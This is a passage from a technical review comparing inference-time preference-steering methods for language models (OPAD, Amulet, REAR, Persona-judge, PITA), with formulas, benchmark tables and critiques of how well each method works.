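OPAD's update is the tilt described above, with one addition. The reward for a candidate token yₜ also includes the log ratio of the previous token:

r = log( p_c(yₜ) / p(yₜ) ) + log( p_c(yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ₋₁) )

The second term should make no difference, because yₜ₋₁ is already fixed. Its ratio is the same for every candidate yₜ and cancels when the probabilities are renormalised. The paper's derivation covers a reward for complete answers, then moves to single tokens without explaining the extra term. Yet in an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report that the term helps. With both terms, OPAD on Mistral-7B won 38.3% of comparisons with ordinary prompting and lost 22.3%. With only the current token's term, it won 30.3% and lost 22.0%. This may be because their program adds the previous position's log ratios for the whole vocabulary, which would differ between candidates and so wouldn't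 cancel. In that case, the published formula wouldn't describe the program. Some of the gap may also be noise, since each test used 400 prompts.

The next table compares OPAD with ordinary prompting that uses the same principle. In the role tests, the model had to answer as a researcher, a manager, a poet or a talk show host. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the answers. The figures are percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

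| Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5 / 24.8 | 30.3 / 22.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.5 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 7.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8 / 25.3 | 46.5 / 15.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5 / 27.3 | 39.5 / 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.5 / 16.5 | 35.0 / 15.0 |

OPAD helps most with mid-sized models that can play a role but don't fully follow the instruction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in the table with extensive preference training, the difference on helpfulness and harmlessness is within the margin of error, but the advantage on role-playing is still clear.

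Zhu and colleagues also compared OPAD with best-of-16, using a reward model trained on dialogue and summaries, the same two kinds of data as the test. On average, GPT-4 Turbo preferred OPAD in 27.5% of comparisons and best-of-16 in 30.7%. That is a good result for OPAD, which runs the model twice per token instead of generating sixteen complete answers. But the dialogue test somewhat favored OPAD, because its principle and the judge's instructions list nearly the same qualities, including adding background information.

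On the role tests, strengthening OPAD's steering by lowering β from 2 to 0.5 cut its win rate from 55.5% to 39.0% and raised its loss rate from 7.3% to 48.8%.

### Amulet

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, treat the choice of each token as an online learning problem, in which a learner improves a decision over many rounds. The first distribution, π₁, is the prompted model's p_c. In round t, the program gives each token a utility,

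uₜ = α · log( πₜ / p )

It then looks for the distribution with the highest total utility over all rounds so far, minus a penalty for moving away from π₁ (with strength λ) and another for moving away from πₜ (with strength 1/η). The solution has a closed form:

πₜ₊₁ ∝ exp( [ η · (u₁ + … + uₜ) + ληt · log π₁ + log πₜ ] / (ληt + 1) )

The base model doesn't have to run again between rounds, so 60 rounds take little longer than one. Zhang and colleagues set α and λ to 2 and η to 10.

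The rounds turn out to be unnecessary. Substituting the utility into the update shows that every πₜ has the form

p_c · ( p_c / p )^k

and that only the exponent k changes. It is 0 at the start, 0.95 after one update, 1.46 after two and about 4.6 in round 60. At its published settings, Amulet is therefore the simple tilt with β ≈ 0.22, and in the example above it would choose "Well" 95% of the time. Adding rounds only makes the steering stronger. With α equal to λ, k never settles but grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper does prove convergence, but the proof requires η · (λ + 1) to be below 1, and at these settings it is 30.

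The experiments used four models and questions from four datasets, with prompts such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible." A reward model, ArmoRM-8B, scored how well each answer followed instructions. Each cell shows the average score over the four datasets for prompting alone, Linear Alignment and Amulet, in that order.

| Base model | Creative | Verbose | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
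| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 / 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.33 / 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 / 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.34 / 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.52 |

In the main test, Amulet had the highest score in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference, and Linear Alignment in 20%. With four more preferences (sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex), the shares were 57.8% and 32.8%. Linear Alignment did better at formal answers with Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and for all four main preferences when Llama-2-7B answered questions from the HelpSteer dataset. For verbose and complex answers, Qwen2-7B scored lower with Amulet than with no preference prompt.

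This pattern would make sense if the two methods differed mainly in strength, with some models and preferences tolerating stronger steering than others. A comparison at equal strength would settle the question. Amulet also had an advantage in tuning, because Zhang and colleagues chose η, α and λ by ArmoRM's scores for creative answers from Llama-3.1-8B on one of the four datasets. Llama-3.1-8B is also the model on which Amulet won every combination. GPT-4o, their second judge, rated Amulet more favourably, preferring its answers to Linear Alignment's 62.2% of the time even with Qwen2-7B.

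An exponent of 4.6 is risky because it can greatly amplify rare tokens. Suppose the prompt raises a nonsense token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. That ratio of 100, raised to the power 4.6, is about 1.6 billion, so the program would pick the token almost every time unless it had first discarded unlikely candidates. In one of the paper's examples of a verbose answer, Llama-3.1-8B describes protecting personal data abroad as an "unwavelmable" task.

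### REAR: ranking whole answers

A program can avoid that danger by applying the same reward only to answers that the base model has already written. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, treat an answer's log-probability as its reward, as GenARM does. The unprompted model's log-probability then measures how well an answer suits the question. What the prompt adds, log(p_c/p), measures how well it suits the preference. REAR multiplies the second part by λ:

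score = log p(answer) + λ · log( p_c(answer) / p(answer) )

At λ = 1, the score is the prompted model's ordinary log-probability. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 20, which corresponds to tilting the prompted model with β ≈ 0.05.

Suppose a student wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. One answer suggests a study group and has a log-probability of −46 without the preference in the prompt and −40 with it. Another suggests a quiz game, and its log-probabilities are −39 and −38. Under ordinary prompting, the quiz game is the more likely answer. At λ = 20, the study group scores −46 + 20 · 6 = 74 and the quiz game scores −39 + 20 · 1 = −19, so REAR picks the study group.

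Such strong weighting would ruin an answer if it acted on every token. Here it only ranks 16 samples, and best-of-16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as it was. A weakness is that the score sums over tokens without correcting for length. If the average token has a log-probability of −0.5 and the preference raises it by 0.1, each additional token adds 1.5 points on average.

Because the score is a sum over tokens, it also applies to partial answers. The second version of REAR uses this in a tree search, which generates several candidates for each line and continues from the best. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The multiple-choice scores come from an answer key, and GPT-4.1 judged the other three tests.

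| Method | Stated preference | Multiple choice | Implied preference | Custom instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 67.0 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 75.3 |
| Linear Alignment | 64.2 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Amulet | 68.5 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 75.4 |
| Best-of-16, judged by the base model | 69.0 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 76.1 |
| Best-of-16 with REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 | 16.2 | 76.3 |
| Tree search with REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 | 19.1 | 76.8 |

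REAR is clearly ahead when the user has stated a preference. But on the multiple-choice test, the only one without an LLM judge, Linear Alignment did about as well as REAR did, using a single answer.

Zhang and colleagues also compared REAR with an external evaluator, running best-of-16 with Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a strong general reward model from 2024. REAR did better on three of four tasks and took 14 times as long as a single answer, compared with 23.5 times for the external reward model. General reward models capture little of what distinguishes one user from another, so a base model given the user's preference may be better at evaluating how well an answer fits it. The result is weaker evidence about general quality. As λ rises, preference scores go up and helpfulness goes down.

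The score depends on whether the prompt is relevant. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.6% when it wrote a single answer with no added prompt. Best-of-16 with REAR raised this to 82.6% with a prompt to act as a rigorous mathematician and 81.8% with a short request to solve the problem step by step. With a prompt to act as a creative fiction writer, the figure was 74.8%.

### Asking the model to judge itself

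The fourth row of that table shows the results of asking the base model directly whether each of its answers is one that people would prefer. This helped less than REAR on all four tests. The question was not ideal, because it asked about helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, while the user's preference appeared only in the system prompt. Still, the result suggests that a small model's probabilities can contain information about a preference that is missing from its explicit judgements.

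With RAIN, the base model evaluates its own unfinished text during generation, rewinds if the evaluation is poor, and tries another continuation. This is slow, taking 1.93 seconds per finished token in the *Amulet* experiments, compared with 0.11 for Amulet and 0.02 for ordinary prompting.

In *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the base model drafts up to four tokens under one preference prompt, then checks them under a second. If a drafted token has probability q under the first prompt and p under the second, the program keeps it with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the second prompt makes more likely than the first. The two prompts then swap roles.

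The paper proves that this rule makes every token appear exactly as often as it would under the judging prompt alone, although the procedure looks like a search for tokens that both preferences accept. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 under the drafting prompt and 0.3 under the judging prompt. The model drafts it 60% of the time and the program keeps it half of those times, so it appears 30% of the time. The rule comes from speculative decoding, where it keeps a large model's output unchanged while a small model's drafts speed up generation. Persona-judge therefore alternates between following one prompt and following the other, a few tokens at a time.

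Alternating may still work better than stating several preferences at once. On one dataset, Persona-judge beat direct use of the same prompts 54% to 92% of the time across nine models that had to be creative, touching and vivid together. The percentages are all even numbers, so the test may have used only 50 prompts, and each figure could be off by several points.

The main results are less convincing. The average of four reward-model scores rose from 0.87 for the base model to 0.93, compared with 0.90 for Aligner. But 0.93 came from the best of six draft lengths, and the other five scored between 0.82 and 0.89 with no trend. Since draft length affects only how often the prompts swap roles, most of this variation is probably noise.

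### PITA still needs preference feedback

PITA removes the reward model but keeps the preference data. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, argue that fitting a reward model to comparisons is unstable, and that the comparisons themselves contain enough information to guide each token. As a reference answer, they use the one the base model writes by always choosing the most likely token from the current point on. If P is the probability that people prefer some other continuation to the reference, the Bradley-Terry model gives

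log( P / (1 − P) ) = reward of the continuation − reward of the reference

Win probabilities can therefore replace the rewards in the exact value of a partial answer, because the reference's own reward is the same for every candidate token and cancels out.

In practice, PITA trains a small guidance model to predict the average win rate after each possible next token. As with Controlled Decoding, averaging loses some information. If one token leads to continuations that all win half the time, and another leads equally often to continuations that win 90% and 10% of the time, both average 50%. But at β = 1, the exact value of the second token is 1.5 points higher.

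To train its guidance model, PITA writes part of an answer with the current guidance, completes it in several ways with the base model, collects a comparison of each completion with the reference, and updates the guidance model's predictions. On grade-school mathematics, PITA raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 69.1% to 77.1%. A similar method that learned from true right-or-wrong labels reached 78.4%. When that method instead used a reward model trained on comparisons, it reached only 67.2%, below the unsteered model.

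That supports the claim that an intermediate reward model can do harm, but it does not remove the need for an evaluator. Another language model provided the feedback in this experiment, and the guidance model, which scores tokens, is trained separately. Bobbili and colleagues list the need for high-quality preference data among PITA's limitations.

### What the base model has to supply

The methods that use no external evaluator at all depend on the user and the base model. The user must be able to put the preference into words. The system also has to learn that a preference has changed before it can rewrite the prompt, and HorizonBench showed that models often miss changes the user hasn't stated. A developer could use a learned prompt as the preference prompt, but finding one usually requires a judge or preference data.

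The base model also has to respond to the preference prompt. If it refuses a request with and without that prompt, the ratio is close to 1 for every token, and no value of β has much effect. *Amulet* lists this as a limitation, along with questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The *REAR* experiments show the same problem in long conversations. When the question immediately followed the stated preference, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0 alone and 77.7 with tree search. With 100 unrelated turns in between, the scores were 4.0 and 7.2. Steering nearly doubled the score in the long conversations, but it stayed low because the model had almost stopped taking the preference into account.

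The opposite problem is that the ratio includes every change the prompt causes, even those nobody asked for. Suppose a user asks for short answers, and the prompt lowers the probability that the model includes a safety warning from 60% to 30%. Tilting at β = 1 lowers it to 11%, and Amulet's exponent of 4.6 lowers it to about 0.1%. An external reward model for safety might detect the missing warning, but these methods have no second source of information that could reveal the error.

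In a published example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the best mobile phone brand and prompts it to answer sycophantically. With the prompt alone, the model explains that the choice depends on budget and needs. With Amulet, it flatters the user but also changes its advice, declaring the Samsung Galaxy series "the paragon of mobile phone excellence". Amulet's developers warn that it could amplify a harmful request in the same way.

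### Computation and tuning

Running the base model with two prompts roughly doubles the computation. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.037 seconds per token with ordinary decoding of Vicuna-7B and 0.073 with OPAD, with almost no change in peak memory. The added computation grows with the size of the base model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the second run needs about as much computation as the first, while a 7-billion-parameter evaluator would need about a tenth as much. These methods save the cost of labels and training, but a developer with a large base model and many users might spend more on the second run than a small evaluator would have cost.

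REAR takes less compute per answer than you might expect from its 16 samples, since the model can score a finished answer under the second prompt in one parallel pass. But all these methods need the base model's probabilities.

Every method in this section also needed an evaluator during development. Reward models or LLM judges scored most of the outputs, and researchers used the scores to choose settings such as Amulet's α and η. REAR's λ was the most stable setting. When Zhang and colleagues chose it again on separate validation data, they got the same value in seven of eight cases. For a new kind of task with no trusted judge, a developer could still run any of these methods, but could not measure whether β = 2 improves the answers or whether β = 0.5 ruins them.
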